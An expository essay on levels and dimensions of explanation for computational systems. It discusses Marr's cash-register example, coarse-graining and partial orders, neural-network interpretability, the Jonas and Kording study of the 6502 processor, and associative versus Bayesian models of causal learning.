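# Levels and dimensions of explanation for computational systems

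## What levels and dimensions of explanation are

A machine that computes something usually has more than one correct explanation. An engineer can trace the currents in a pocket calculator, and a mathematician who has never seen inside one can explain what it computes and why its answers are right. Cognitive scientists and philosophers often call these explanations "levels". The best-known way of sorting them comes from *Vision* (1982) by David Marr, a British neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who introduced his scheme using the example of a supermarket cash register.

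David Marr thought that fully understanding a cash register requires three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what the register does and why. The algorithmic level covers how it does this, which includes how it represents numbers and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that turns the inputs into the output. If a customer buys one item for 36 cents and another for 59, the inputs are the two prices and the output is their total, 95 cents. The implementational level covers the physical device that carries out the steps.

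The computational level describes what the register does and why. It maps the pair (36, 59) to 95, however the numbers are written. To explain why it adds, Marr asked what shoppers expect of a bill and came up with four rules. First, buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price unchanged. Second, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total. Third, splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately gives the same total. Fourth, returning an item for a refund cancels its price. A register that multiplied would break the first rule, since 36 × 0 = 0 and a customer who bought one item and nothing else would get it free.

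Marr called it a theorem that these rules define addition, which is slightly too strong. An operation that cubes both prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root also obeys all four rules, and it would charge about 63 cents for this basket. For prices in whole cents, addition is the only operation that also obeys a fifth rule, that a one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent. Marr's argument keeps the same form with this rule added. What shoppers regard as a proper bill determines the function, which explains why the register should compute that function and no other.

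At the algorithmic level, the register holds each price as decimal digits and adds 36 and 59 starting from the right. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, and because 15 is more than 9, it records the 5 and carries the 1. It then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, giving 95. Other procedures reach the same total. A person adding in their head may well start from the left, with 30 + 50 = 80, then 6 + 9 = 15, then 80 + 15 = 95. In binary, 36 is 100100, 59 is 111011 and the sum is 1011111. The only carry in the binary addition comes out of the leftmost column, rather than the units column as in decimal.

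Marr said little about how the register works inside, and McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, suggested two possibilities, metal wheels with ten notches or digital circuits. In the wheel version, the units wheel starts at 6, turns nine notches and stops at 5. As it passes from 9 to 0, a projecting tooth pushes the tens wheel forward by one. The tens wheel starts at 3, turns five notches for the second price and one for the push, and stops at 9. An electronic register might store each decimal digit as four on-off signals, with 6 as 0110 and 9 as 1001. Its circuit adds them to get 1111, detects a value above nine, and adds 0110 to skip the six patterns that stand for no decimal digit. The result is 0101, which is 5, and a 1 carried to the next digit.

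Marr stressed that the three levels constrain each other only loosely, and some facts need to be explained at one level in particular. If the register charges 85 cents for this basket, the computational description shows only that 85 is wrong. The algorithmic description suggests a lost carry, in which case 31 + 52, which needs no carry, will still come out correctly as 83. Finding the worn tooth requires opening the machine and examining it at the implementation level. Marr took his own examples from vision. He attributed afterimages mainly to the physical mechanisms of the eye, but he thought few people would accept an account of the Necker cube (a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations) that didn't mention the two three-dimensional shapes it can depict.

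Marr (1976) earlier listed four levels instead of three in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with separate levels for the mechanisms an algorithm uses and the hardware that realises them.

### Detail, grain and kind

"Level" also has a narrower meaning that is easier to make exact. A description is at a higher level of abstraction when it leaves out more detail. Floridi (2008), in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, gives the example of a traffic light. A driver needs to know only whether it shows red, amber or green, but an engineer building one needs to know the wavelength of the light. The wavelength determines the colour, but many wavelengths count as red, so the driver's description is at the higher level.

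List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, turns this into a definition. Take every state the system could be in. A description sorts those states into groups and treats all the states in a group as the same, which is known as coarse-graining. Description A is higher than description B if two conditions hold:

- whenever B treats two states as the same, A does too;
- A treats at least one pair of states as the same that B tells apart.

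Grain is the size of the units a description uses, such as whole wheels or single teeth. Coarse-grained descriptions often leave out detail, but they don't have to. A survey that measures the register's wheels to a thousandth of a millimetre uses larger units than a list of which teeth have snapped off, but contains far more detail. In *Levels*, Craver makes a related distinction between levels of parts and wholes, such as a tooth and its wheel, and Marr's three levels, which are three ways of describing one whole machine.

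A dimension of description is a way in which two explanations can differ in kind, without either having to be more detailed. McClamrock's example is the carburettor, which mixes air with fuel in older petrol engines. The same valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. A mechanic can describe the valve by its shape and movement or by its job in the engine, and both descriptions have the same level of detail. The shape does not determine the job, which depends on where the valve sits, and valves of different shapes could do the same job.

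Marr's levels differ in both grain and context. Moving from the carrying procedure to "it adds" leaves out the steps, while moving from "it adds" to "addition is what shoppers expect" leaves out nothing and adds information about the shoppers. McClamrock objected that Marr's levels conflate a change of grain with a change of context, and Danks (2013), in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*, identifies three dimensions that the levels force to vary together.

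### Single hierarchies and partial orders

In a single hierarchy, any two descriptions can stand in order, one higher and one lower. In a partial order some pairs have an order and others have none. Floridi imagines watching a game of chess through views that show only part of the position, and with one addition his example gives four descriptions of the same board:

- the full position, square by square;
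- the files view, which shows which pieces stand in each column;
- the ranks view, which shows which pieces stand in each row;
- the inventory, which lists the pieces still in play.

The full position is the lowest because it determines the other three. The inventory is the highest because anyone can compile it from either the files view or the ranks view. Those two views have no order between them. Two positions that differ only in whether a white knight stands on b1 or b3 look identical by files but different by ranks. The reverse is true when the choice is between b1 and g1. Each view distinguishes positions that the other does not, so List's definition puts neither above the other. Without the ranks view, the remaining three would form a single hierarchy.

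The lack of an order between the two views does not put them at the same level. Craver recommends asking three questions about any talk of levels: what sort of thing is being ordered, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items at the same level. In the chess example, the first two questions have clear answers and the third has none. The lack of an order also does not prove that the views differ in kind, since files and ranks are the same kind of description but leave out different things.

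List suggests that biology and geology may likewise both be at a higher level than physics, although neither is higher than the other.

### What an explanation has to provide

Rounding a measurement to fewer decimal places produces a higher-level description but teaches us nothing, as Robertson and Wilson (2024) point out in *Levels of Explanation*. A description must do more than leave out detail to count as an explanation, and three ways of doing so matter most for computational systems.

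A good explanation shows how the outcome would change if the conditions changed, a requirement Woodward (1997) made central. We can work out from the carrying procedure that if the second item had cost 52 cents, there would have been no carry and the total would have been 88. Hitchcock and Woodward connect questions about such changes to interventions, which are idealised manipulations that set the explaining factor to a new value and affect the outcome only through that factor. Holding back the tooth that pushes the tens wheel counts as an intervention on the carry, but kicking the machine does not, because a kick may also shift the wheels directly.

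It can also predict new cases. The theory of addition predicts the total for any combination of prices, as long as the register has enough digits to display it. A complete file of old receipts matches everything the register has ever done, but it can't be used to look up the total for a combination that nobody has bought before.

A computational-level explanation can also give reasons why a system computes a particular function. For Marr, this meant showing that the function suits the task, as *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) argues about his work on vision. Danks asks for more from anyone who claims that a system behaves as it does because that behaviour is best. They need evidence of pressures strong enough to have pushed the system towards the best behaviour, which he finds cognitive scientists often fail to supply. With a cash register the pressure is obvious, since a shop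 would soon replace a machine that got the bills wrong.

An explanation may do well on one of these dimensions and badly on another, which is one reason to keep several explanations. They need not compete, as Robertson and Wilson show with the example of a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of the fire, but a lightning strike and a changing climate can both be correct, since one concerns the weather that day and the other the climate behind it.

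Philosophers disagree about how much detail a good explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes two positions. Michael Strevens would leave out every detail that makes no difference to the event being explained, so an explanation of why a window broke omits whatever affected only the pattern of the cracks. Craver holds that a model which omits relevant parts of a mechanism is only a sketch of an explanation. Much of the dispute seems to be about what "relevant" means, which depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know about the pattern of the cracks needs the details that Strevens would leave out when explaining the break.

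Much of the appeal of higher-level explanations comes from multiple realisability, which means that one higher-level description can be true of systems that differ in detail. A circuit, a set of wheels and a child with a pencil can all follow the same carrying procedure. Marr mentions a computer made from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe. In philosophy, the idea became famous through a 1967 argument by Hilary Putnam, which Polger (2024) recounts in *Multiple Realizability*. Putnam argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry but are unlikely to share one kind of brain state, so hunger is not identical with any one kind of brain state. Many philosophers went on to conclude that psychology does not reduce to neuroscience.

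That conclusion depends on real cases in which the higher-level process is the same but the realisers differ in a way that matters. Critics doubt that there are as many such cases as people assumed. One favourite case was a group of ferrets whose optic nerves surgeons had redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, but much worse than ordinary ferrets, as Polger reports, and their rewired tissue had developed some of the anatomy of normal visual cortex. So it is doubtful that the process was the same or that the tissue was so different.

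Explaining a particular machine requires less than this. McClamrock argues that the higher-level process only has to be one that would account for the behaviour regardless of what carried it out. That can be true of a cash register even if only one kind is ever built.

### Neural networks

Engineers know all the parts of an artificial neural network but often don't know its algorithm, whereas the designer of a cash register chose the algorithm before building the parts. The network may not even have an exact algorithm. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a system of symbols and rules can be the right computational-level account of a problem even when the system that solves it, such as a neural network, approximates those rules very closely rather than following them exactly.

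The basic unit, a neuron, is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1, the sum is 4 and the neuron outputs 4. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −2 and the neuron would output 0. The output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as inputs.

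Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

Large language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer updates these lists in two steps. In the attention step, each position collects information from earlier positions, in amounts that depend on the current contents of the lists. Then a block of ordinary neurons processes each position separately. At the end, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

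Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that they can treat as meaningful units. The activations form a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a feature is often a direction in that space. A circuit is a part of the network, including its connections, that carries out a particular task.

Researchers test such claims by intervening on the network. They can set an activation to zero or to its average, or overwrite it with the value it had on a different input. Suppose a network adds numbers, and researchers think a certain group of activations holds the carry. They run the network on 31 + 52, which has no carry, copy those activations into a run on 36 + 59, and check whether the answer drops from 95 to 85. A drop to 85 is good evidence for the claim. If the network produces nonsense, the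 result is harder to interpret, because the copied values may have put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. When interventions on a simple model systematically match interventions on the network, the relation between the two is called causal abstraction.

For any set of explanations of one system, we can ask whether they differ in amount of detail, in grain, or in kind. We can also ask whether there is an order that covers all of them or only some of the pairs.

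## A conventional computer whose design is known

The MOS 6502 is a processor that went on sale in 1975. The Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Computer System, a games console, all used it or a close variant. Engineers designed every part of it and can explain what each part is for, so it is a fair test of ideas about levels. If descriptions of a 6502 don't fall into a single hierarchy, gaps in our knowledge of the machine can't be the reason.

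### One addition, five descriptions

Suppose a shop uses a 6502 computer as its till, and a customer again buys two items for 36 and 59 cents.

The finest-grained description covers logic gates, which are small circuits whose output depends on whether their inputs are on (1) or off (0). A NAND gate outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. In the 6502's NAND gates, two transistors (electrically controlled switches) in series pull the output down to 0 only when both are on. Gates combine into one-bit adders, each of which takes one binary digit from each price, plus a carry from the neighbouring adder, and outputs a digit and a new carry. Eight of these adders side by side can add 36 and 59 in binary, with a single carry from the 32s column to the 64s column.

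Machine code describes the same event as a series of numbers in memory, which the processor reads in turn. Assembly language replaces the numbers that are instructions with short words. The whole program takes seven numbers:

| Machine code | Assembly language | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | CLC | sets the carry to 0 |
| 169 36 | LDA #36 | puts 36 in the accumulator, the register used for arithmetic |
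| 105 59 | ADC #59 | adds 59 to it |
| 133 16 | STA 16 | stores the result at memory address 16 |

A programmer can ignore all of this by writing in Lisp, a language built around lists that several companies sold for 6502 home computers. A Lisp function can compute the bill with one rule. The total is 0 if the list of prices is empty, and otherwise it is the first price plus the total of the rest. For the list (36 59), this gives 36 + (59 + 0). The program refers to the first price as `(car prices)` and doesn't specify how the machine finds it. The prices might sit next to each other in memory, or each might be stored with the address of the next. McClamrock points out that the same program could run on a machine with a completely different architecture.

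The shop's accountant describes a sale of 95 cents, which adds to the day's takings and reduces the stock by two items.

Higher-level descriptions simplify, so they can be wrong in some cases. An eight-bit register can't hold a number above 255, so adding prices of 200 and 100 cents leaves 44 in the accumulator, and only the carry records the missing 256. McClamrock requires a higher-level description to come close enough to the real behaviour over the normal range of working conditions. He would call a device an adder if it went wrong only for astronomically large sums, but probably not if it went wrong for anything above 7. By that standard, the program in the table adds well enough for a sweet shop, where totals normally stay within 255 cents, but not for a jeweller's, where they normally exceed it.

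### Grain and context

McClamrock lists almost the same descriptions in a standard example of a system with many levels. He then argues that the steps between them are of more than one kind.

Going from logic gates to machine code changes the grain, since a single instruction covers the switching of many gates. Going from machine code to assembly language keeps the same grain, since each line of assembly stands for one instruction, but assembly describes each number by its role in the program, or what McClamrock calls its context. If the first item had cost 105 cents, the program would contain the number 105 twice, once as a price and once as the instruction to add. The two memory cells would be in exactly the same state, but the assembly version would show one as #105 and the other as ADC because of where each number comes in the program.

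The two listings are equally detailed, and anyone who knows where the program starts can convert between them. McClamrock calls the match rough, and real assembly programs do contain a little more information than the numbers. For example, programmers usually give address 16 a name such as TOTAL, which nobody could recover from the numbers alone.

What counts as context depends on the grain. To someone writing Lisp, "get the first item on the list" describes a step, whose role might be "get the name of the student with the highest score". To someone reading machine code, the same phrase describes a role that a particular series of instructions plays in this program but might not play in another.

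Marr's step from "it adds" to the carrying procedure splits one operation into several and also removes context, because it describes only the symbols and not the numbers they stand for. Craver notes that a subtraction procedure can carry out division if the inputs are logarithms. For example, the same steps that subtract 1 from 3 to get 2 also divide 1,000 by 10 to get 100 if the symbols stand for base-10 logarithms.

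McClamrock finds the same double change between the algorithm and the implementation. Researchers break the algorithm's basic steps into smaller parts and also switch from describing symbols to describing physical mechanisms. These two changes need not occur together. For example, more code carries out `(car prices)`, so its immediate implementation also consists of symbols.

McClamrock rejects three readings that might save Marr's scheme, in which the levels differ only in grain, only in context, or always in both. If they differ only in grain, the scheme implies that brains have exactly three levels of organisation, which is a bold empirical claim and probably false. Computers often have more, since one program can simulate a machine on which another program runs. If the levels differ only in context, the scheme leaves out that a description of a task is coarser than a description of any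 procedure that could perform it. And if each step between levels has to change both, the scheme has no place for the step from machine code to assembly.

His repair is to treat the number of levels as something to find out about each system. A brain might have many levels at which it follows an algorithm, or none. At each level that does exist, researchers can ask three kinds of question, here with the Lisp program as the example:

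- What are the parts and steps? The program takes the first price and adds it to the total of the rest.
- What do they contribute to the whole system? They work out what the customer owes.
- What carries out the steps that this level treats as basic? Machine code finds the first item and adds the numbers.

The same three questions apply again to the machine code, whose basic steps are the work of logic gates.

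Grain and context can each change in two directions, so there could be four moves away from the algorithm and five perspectives in all, but McClamrock rules out two of the moves. Researchers can't remove context from an algorithm without also breaking it into smaller parts, because an algorithm already describes symbols purely by their form, which leaves no context to remove. They also can't easily move to a coarser grain without adding context, because they wouldn't know which parts to group together until they knew what the groups were for. The first argument follows from the definition of an algorithm, but the second is a claim about how research works, and a method that found the right groups from the wiring alone would be a counterexample.

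In 1985, the psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that standard psychological theories were at the algorithmic level and that the neural network models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart only described an implementation. They replied that their models were at the algorithmic level and competed directly with his. If a system can have several algorithmic levels, as the repair allows, both kinds of theory might be true.

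The five descriptions of the till do not form a single hierarchy. Neither machine code nor assembly is more detailed than the other. The accountant's description is also not just a less detailed version of the Lisp program. The same program could add up calories for a dietitian, and a different program could produce the same accounts, so neither description determines the other. Logic gates, machine code and Lisp do form a hierarchy, from finest to coarsest grain, which is probably why the whole list looks like one.

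### Levels of things and levels of theories

In the 1980s, Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian cognitive scientist, proposed a different way to divide up computers and minds, into semantic, symbolic and physical levels. The semantic level concerns what states represent, such as numbers or a person's beliefs. The symbolic level concerns how a system stores and processes symbols, whatever they represent. The physical level, which he called biological in the case of people, concerns the matter that carries out this storage and processing. McClamrock's criticism of Marr applies here too, since moving from numbers to the symbols for them changes context as well as grain.

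In *Leveling the Field*, Kersten, West and Brook take a test for whether a level is real from Pylyshyn's 1984 book. If one vocabulary can't express a regularity and a more abstract one can, there is a case for a separate level. The till's levels pass this test. It shows 95 because 36 and 59 make 95, and the same would be true of a till with metal wheels, so the regularity is about numbers. When it adds 200 and 100, it gets 44 because its binary symbols have only eight digits, and arithmetic alone wouldn't predict that result. If the till makes mistakes only when it overheats, the explanation has to mention its physical parts.

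Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, divided systems into levels by the size and speed of their parts. Each level is a collection of components that together produce some function, and each component is made of components from the level below. Larger assemblies take longer to act, so a jump in timescale is a sign of a new level. Newell also argued that such levels ought to exist, because a complicated system is more likely to survive if it is built from stable assemblies of a few parts each. The 6502's timescales fit this scheme well. Its gates switch in a small fraction of a microsecond, and at a typical clock speed of one million cycles per second an instruction takes between two and seven microseconds. A Lisp function that needs a thousand instructions takes several milliseconds. Timing can't separate machine code from assembly, though, since they describe the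 same events.

In 1982 Newell had also proposed a knowledge level, above the level of programs, at which an observer describes a system only by its goals and what it knows. The observer predicts that the system will take actions that it knows will further its goals. If a stock-control program has the goal of keeping flour on the shelf and knows that the flour is running out, the observer can predict, without knowing its code, that it will order more. The knowledge level resembles Pylyshyn's semantic level more than Newell's other levels. Knowledge has no parts of a particular size in this description, so the rule that higher levels are larger and slower does not apply.

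The philosophers of science William Bechtel and Carl Craver have a narrower idea of levels, based on mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity produces some behaviour, and each part is at a lower level than the mechanism as a whole. A one-bit adder, for example, is at a lower level than the eight-bit adder that contains it. To count as a part, a thing must contribute to the behaviour, not just be inside the mechanism. A loose screw inside the till's case plays no role in addition, so it isn't at any level of that mechanism.

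This makes levels local. Craver says it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is at a higher or lower level than the filtering units of the kidney, since neither is part of the other. Likewise, a gate in the till's adder is neither above nor below the spring in its cash drawer. This also gives "the same level" very little meaning. Craver allows that two parts of one mechanism are at the same level, in a weak sense, if neither is part of the other. The accumulator is then at the same level as both the adder and a gate inside the adder, although the gate is at a lower level than the adder. Craver accepts this result and concludes that only the relation between higher and lower matters.

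Kersten and colleagues sort these accounts by two questions. One is whether the levels are levels of things, such as circuits, or of theories and descriptions. The other is whether they are meant to describe how the world is organised or to guide research. Each combination has an example:

| Account | What has levels | What the levels are for |
|---|---|---|
| Marr | theories | guiding research |
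| Pylyshyn | theories | describing how the mind is organised |
| Newell's system levels | things | describing how the mind is organised |
| Bechtel | things | guiding research |

Bechtel is in the last row because he thinks that the parts and activities are real but that their division into levels depends on what researchers want to explain. Kersten and colleagues present all four positions as points on a continuous scale rather than strict categories.

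The classification helps explain why people have misunderstood each other. In 1990 Patricia Churchland, Christof Koch and Terrence Sejnowski compared Marr's three levels with the many levels of organisation in the nervous system and found the fit "poor and confusing". Kersten and colleagues reply that Marr's levels were never meant to match levels of organisation. In a 6502, Marr's questions apply to the transistors, the gates, the adders and the arithmetic unit alike, so it would be an equivalent mistake to object that this list has four items rather than three.

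Marr's place in the table is less certain than it looks. Craver reads Marr's levels as levels of realisation, in which the hardware realises the algorithm and the algorithm, in the right context, realises the computation. Realisation relates properties of the machine rather than theories about it. On either reading, the levels are not related as parts and wholes, so Marr's scheme doesn't compete with a list of components.

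### Studying the 6502 like a brain

So far, the computer's design has been known. McClamrock argues that people who have no idea what a system is for are likely to notice the wrong details. Someone who took a computer for a radio transmitter would measure the bursts of interference from its transistors and ignore the difference between 0s and 1s. He mentions the psychologist Keith Oatley's thought experiment in which explorers find an ordinary microcomputer on a distant planet and study it without knowing what it is. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story, in which researchers measure a computer's voltages and heat and collect machines damaged by hammer blows. They learn which parts are active or necessary for which tasks, but still can't explain how the computer works.

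Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out this kind of study on a simulated 6502. Another team had built the simulation by dissolving the casing of real chips in acid, photographing the silicon and working out the connections of 3,510 transistors. It gives the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as equivalent to an animal's behaviours, and ran each for ten seconds with nobody playing.

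They knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These include the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds and subtracts them. The processor may then write the result to memory before fetching the next instruction. They wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead towards this description.

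One of those methods is the lesion study, in which researchers infer what a part does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
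| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because it suggests that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong* when they perform simple functions that any program can use. The NAND gate shows how a general-purpose part can look specialised. If one of its two transistors is stuck on, the gate gives the wrong output only when that transistor should be off and the other is on. A game that never produces this combination at a moment when it matters will start normally, while one that does will crash. Whether a game crashes therefore depends on which numbers it processes while starting up.

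The mistake involves both grain and context. A transistor has a role in a gate, the gate has a role in an adder, and the adder has a role in carrying out an instruction. That instruction has a role in *Donkey Kong* only because of the program, which is stored in the game cartridge and not in the processor's wiring. A lesion study that links single transistors directly to games leaves out the gates, adders, instructions and program that connect them.

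Recording the chip's activity was just as misleading. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and compared each transistor's rate of switching with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists call such a relationship tuning, and often take it as a clue to what a neuron does. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the paper's five examples is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the pattern comes from differences between stages of the game. Average activity in different areas of the chip also had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

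Some of the analyses found real features of the design. In the part of the chip that holds three of the registers, an algorithm sorted transistors by their connections. One of the resulting groups stores values in time with the clock, and another controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. This is weak evidence against McClamrock's view that researchers can't group parts before they know what the parts are for. It is weak because Jonas and Kording could tell what the groups did only from already knowing the design, and because the algorithm grouped similar transistors, whereas a part such as an adder consists of different transistors that work together.

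Another analysis used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator and that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last sum produced a carry. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

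The last method summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Two of the patterns followed the two phases of the processor's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but the researchers recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. They had also chosen the number six by hand because it gave the clearest results. Even with that help, none of the methods revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, or how gates make up adders and adders make up the arithmetic unit.

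The simulation predicts every voltage, including the effects of any intervention and of games that nobody has tried yet, so lack of data was not the problem. It meets the standards of prediction and intervention almost perfectly, but on its own it does not explain how the processor works. Brown thinks an engineer who has traced a radio's circuit diagram has understood the radio. Jonas and Kording had the equivalent diagram for the 6502 and found that it was not enough. The two views are compatible because an engineer can recognise an amplifier or an adder in a diagram, and the methods from neuroscience do not include that knowledge.

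### What the study lacked

The main criticism of the experiment is that it had no hypothesis about function. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues agree that intervening on a system is not the same as understanding it, and cite the 6502 results in support. But they think that ten seconds of a game with no player hardly counts as behaviour, and that better data from a full game would not have helped either. Such data contain endless patterns, and nothing in the study indicated which ones to follow up. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first note how objects in the game move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip produces this behaviour.

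Krakauer and colleagues' best evidence comes from barn owls, which locate sounds in the dark partly by the difference in arrival time at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this in which signals from each ear travel along delay lines to a row of detectors. Each detector responds only when two signals arrive together, so the position of the active detector indicates the direction of the sound. Researchers later found delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain, largely as Jeffress had predicted. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have understood the circuit without the algorithm. Gerbils turned out to solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so the task alone does not determine which algorithm an animal uses.

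That is a problem for their advice about the 6502. Watching *Space Invaders* shows what the whole system has to do, but a machine could do the same thing without fetching any instructions. The original *Pong* arcade game had no processor, only circuits built for that one game. The most important fact about a 6502 is that it can run any program that fits in its memory, and studying one game won't suggest that. A researcher needs a hypothesis about the processor's function, which is to carry out instructions, as well as one about the game.

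Jonas and Kording largely accept the point about hypotheses. They write that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have searched for them. They would also have liked to control the code, for example by making the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation while they disabled transistors. If disabling a transistor then spoiled only the sums that need a carry, its role would be easy to interpret. They chose not to run custom programs because neuroscientists can't yet do the equivalent with a brain, so their results apply to the methods when used without such programs.

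An earlier test suggests the difficulty does not depend on having thousands of parts. The *Neural system prediction and identification challenge* gave 20 experienced researchers the complete wiring and activity of small artificial networks, and let them run their own experiments. Only one participant came close to working out what a network was for. That network had seven neurons, and the participant began by studying the connections without looking at the activity. The same approach failed on the other networks.

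Other researchers blame the practice of disabling one part at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used a small network that had learned to play *Space Invaders*, scoring 337 on average compared with 148 for random play. Silencing one neuron made almost no difference, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. A neuron that keeps running without one of its inputs can send wrong signals, which may be worse than sending none.

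Fakhar and Hilgetag then disabled many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, which is the average difference the neuron makes to the score when it joins a group of other working neurons, across groups of every size. The neuron that had seemed unimportant now ranked first. The method corrects a flaw in single lesions and might well change the counts for the 6502. But a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes to a score, not what the part does. For example, if a transistor in an adder had a high value for *Donkey Kong*, that value would not show that the transistor helps to add.

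Using a machine like the 6502 to test methods meant for brains or trained networks also carries a risk. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that hand-picked, easily understood test cases favour methods that find the simple mechanisms researchers already expect. People designed the 6502 in separate modules and named each one. A method could become very good at finding adders and registers but be of little use on a network that training had organised differently.

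## Competing models of how people learn causes

Nobody knows the full design of the human mind, so psychologists who model part of it have to decide how much of the model to believe. Two well-known kinds of model, one associative and one Bayesian, describe how people learn what causes what. Their mathematics conflict, but *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints* (Danks, 2013) argues that both can be correct.

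### Two models of the same judgements

*Dynamical Causal Learning*, by Danks, Griffiths and Tenenbaum, discusses an experiment in which people saw forty tanks, some camouflaged, and learned which survived. After every five tanks, they rated the camouflage from −100 (it always prevents destruction) to +100 (it always causes destruction). In one condition, 25% of the camouflaged tanks and 75% of the others survived, and the ratings climbed gradually to a positive value. In another, 25% survived with or without camouflage. People first rated the camouflage as a cause of destruction, then moved their ratings towards zero.

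The best-known associative model is the one that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It gives each possible cause an associative strength, which is a number that measures how much the cause adds to the learner's expectation of the effect. The background, meaning everything that stays the same from case to case, counts as a cause that is always present. After each case, the strength of every cause that was present changes by the same rule, here in the simplified form used by Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*:

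new strength = old strength + learning rate × (outcome − prediction)

The outcome is 1 if the effect occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction is the sum of the strengths of the causes present. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, the background has a strength of 0.25 and the camouflage has a strength of 0.15. A camouflaged tank blows up. The prediction was 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, so the error is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Both strengths rise by 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12, the background to 0.37 and the camouflage to 0.27. If the next tank has no camouflage and survives, the error is −0.37 and the background falls to about 0.30, while the camouflage stays at 0.27.

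The strength of the camouflage eventually settles near the difference between the two rates of destruction, which psychologists call ΔP. In the condition where camouflage was harmful, ΔP is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

A Bayesian model gives each of several hypotheses a probability and updates these by the rules of probability after every case. In the version that Danks and colleagues propose, the three hypotheses are that camouflage causes destruction, prevents it or does nothing. The model also includes a range of possible strengths for the camouflage and the background. The rating is the probability that camouflage causes destruction times its expected strength if it does, minus the same product for prevention. With a 60% chance that camouflage causes destruction, a 10% chance that camouflage prevents it and an expected strength of 0.5 either way, the rating is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, or 25 on the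 scale. Bayesian models are appealing partly because they can yield conclusions from very few cases. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that people can also draw conclusions from samples too small for any statistical test to give a significant result.

The associative model stores one number per cause, whereas the Bayesian model stores a set of hypotheses. They also combine causes differently. If two causes each have a strength of 0.7, the associative model predicts the effect with a probability of 1.4, which is impossible. The Bayesian model treats the causes as independent, so the effect is absent only if both fail, and its probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. For the same reason, the models give different ratings to harmful camouflage. Of every 100 tanks, 25 would have blown up anyway, so camouflage could affect only the other 75, and it destroyed 50 of them. The Bayesian rating therefore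 approaches 67, while the associative rating approaches 50.

### How both could be correct

Danks suggests placing the Bayesian model at Marr's computational level and the associative model at the algorithmic level. The Bayesian model would then describe which judgements the evidence supports, and the associative model would describe how people arrive at them. Both models could be true of people, much as the theory of addition and the carrying procedure are both true of a cash register.

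This works only if the algorithm produces roughly the right judgements, and the original Rescorla-Wagner rule sometimes doesn't. Suppose people first see causes A and C occur together with an effect, and then see A alone produce the effect. They conclude that C does nothing, but the rule leaves C with a moderate strength because it never changes the strength of an absent cause. Danks and colleagues also think that people's settled judgements are generally closer to the Bayesian figure than to ΔP.

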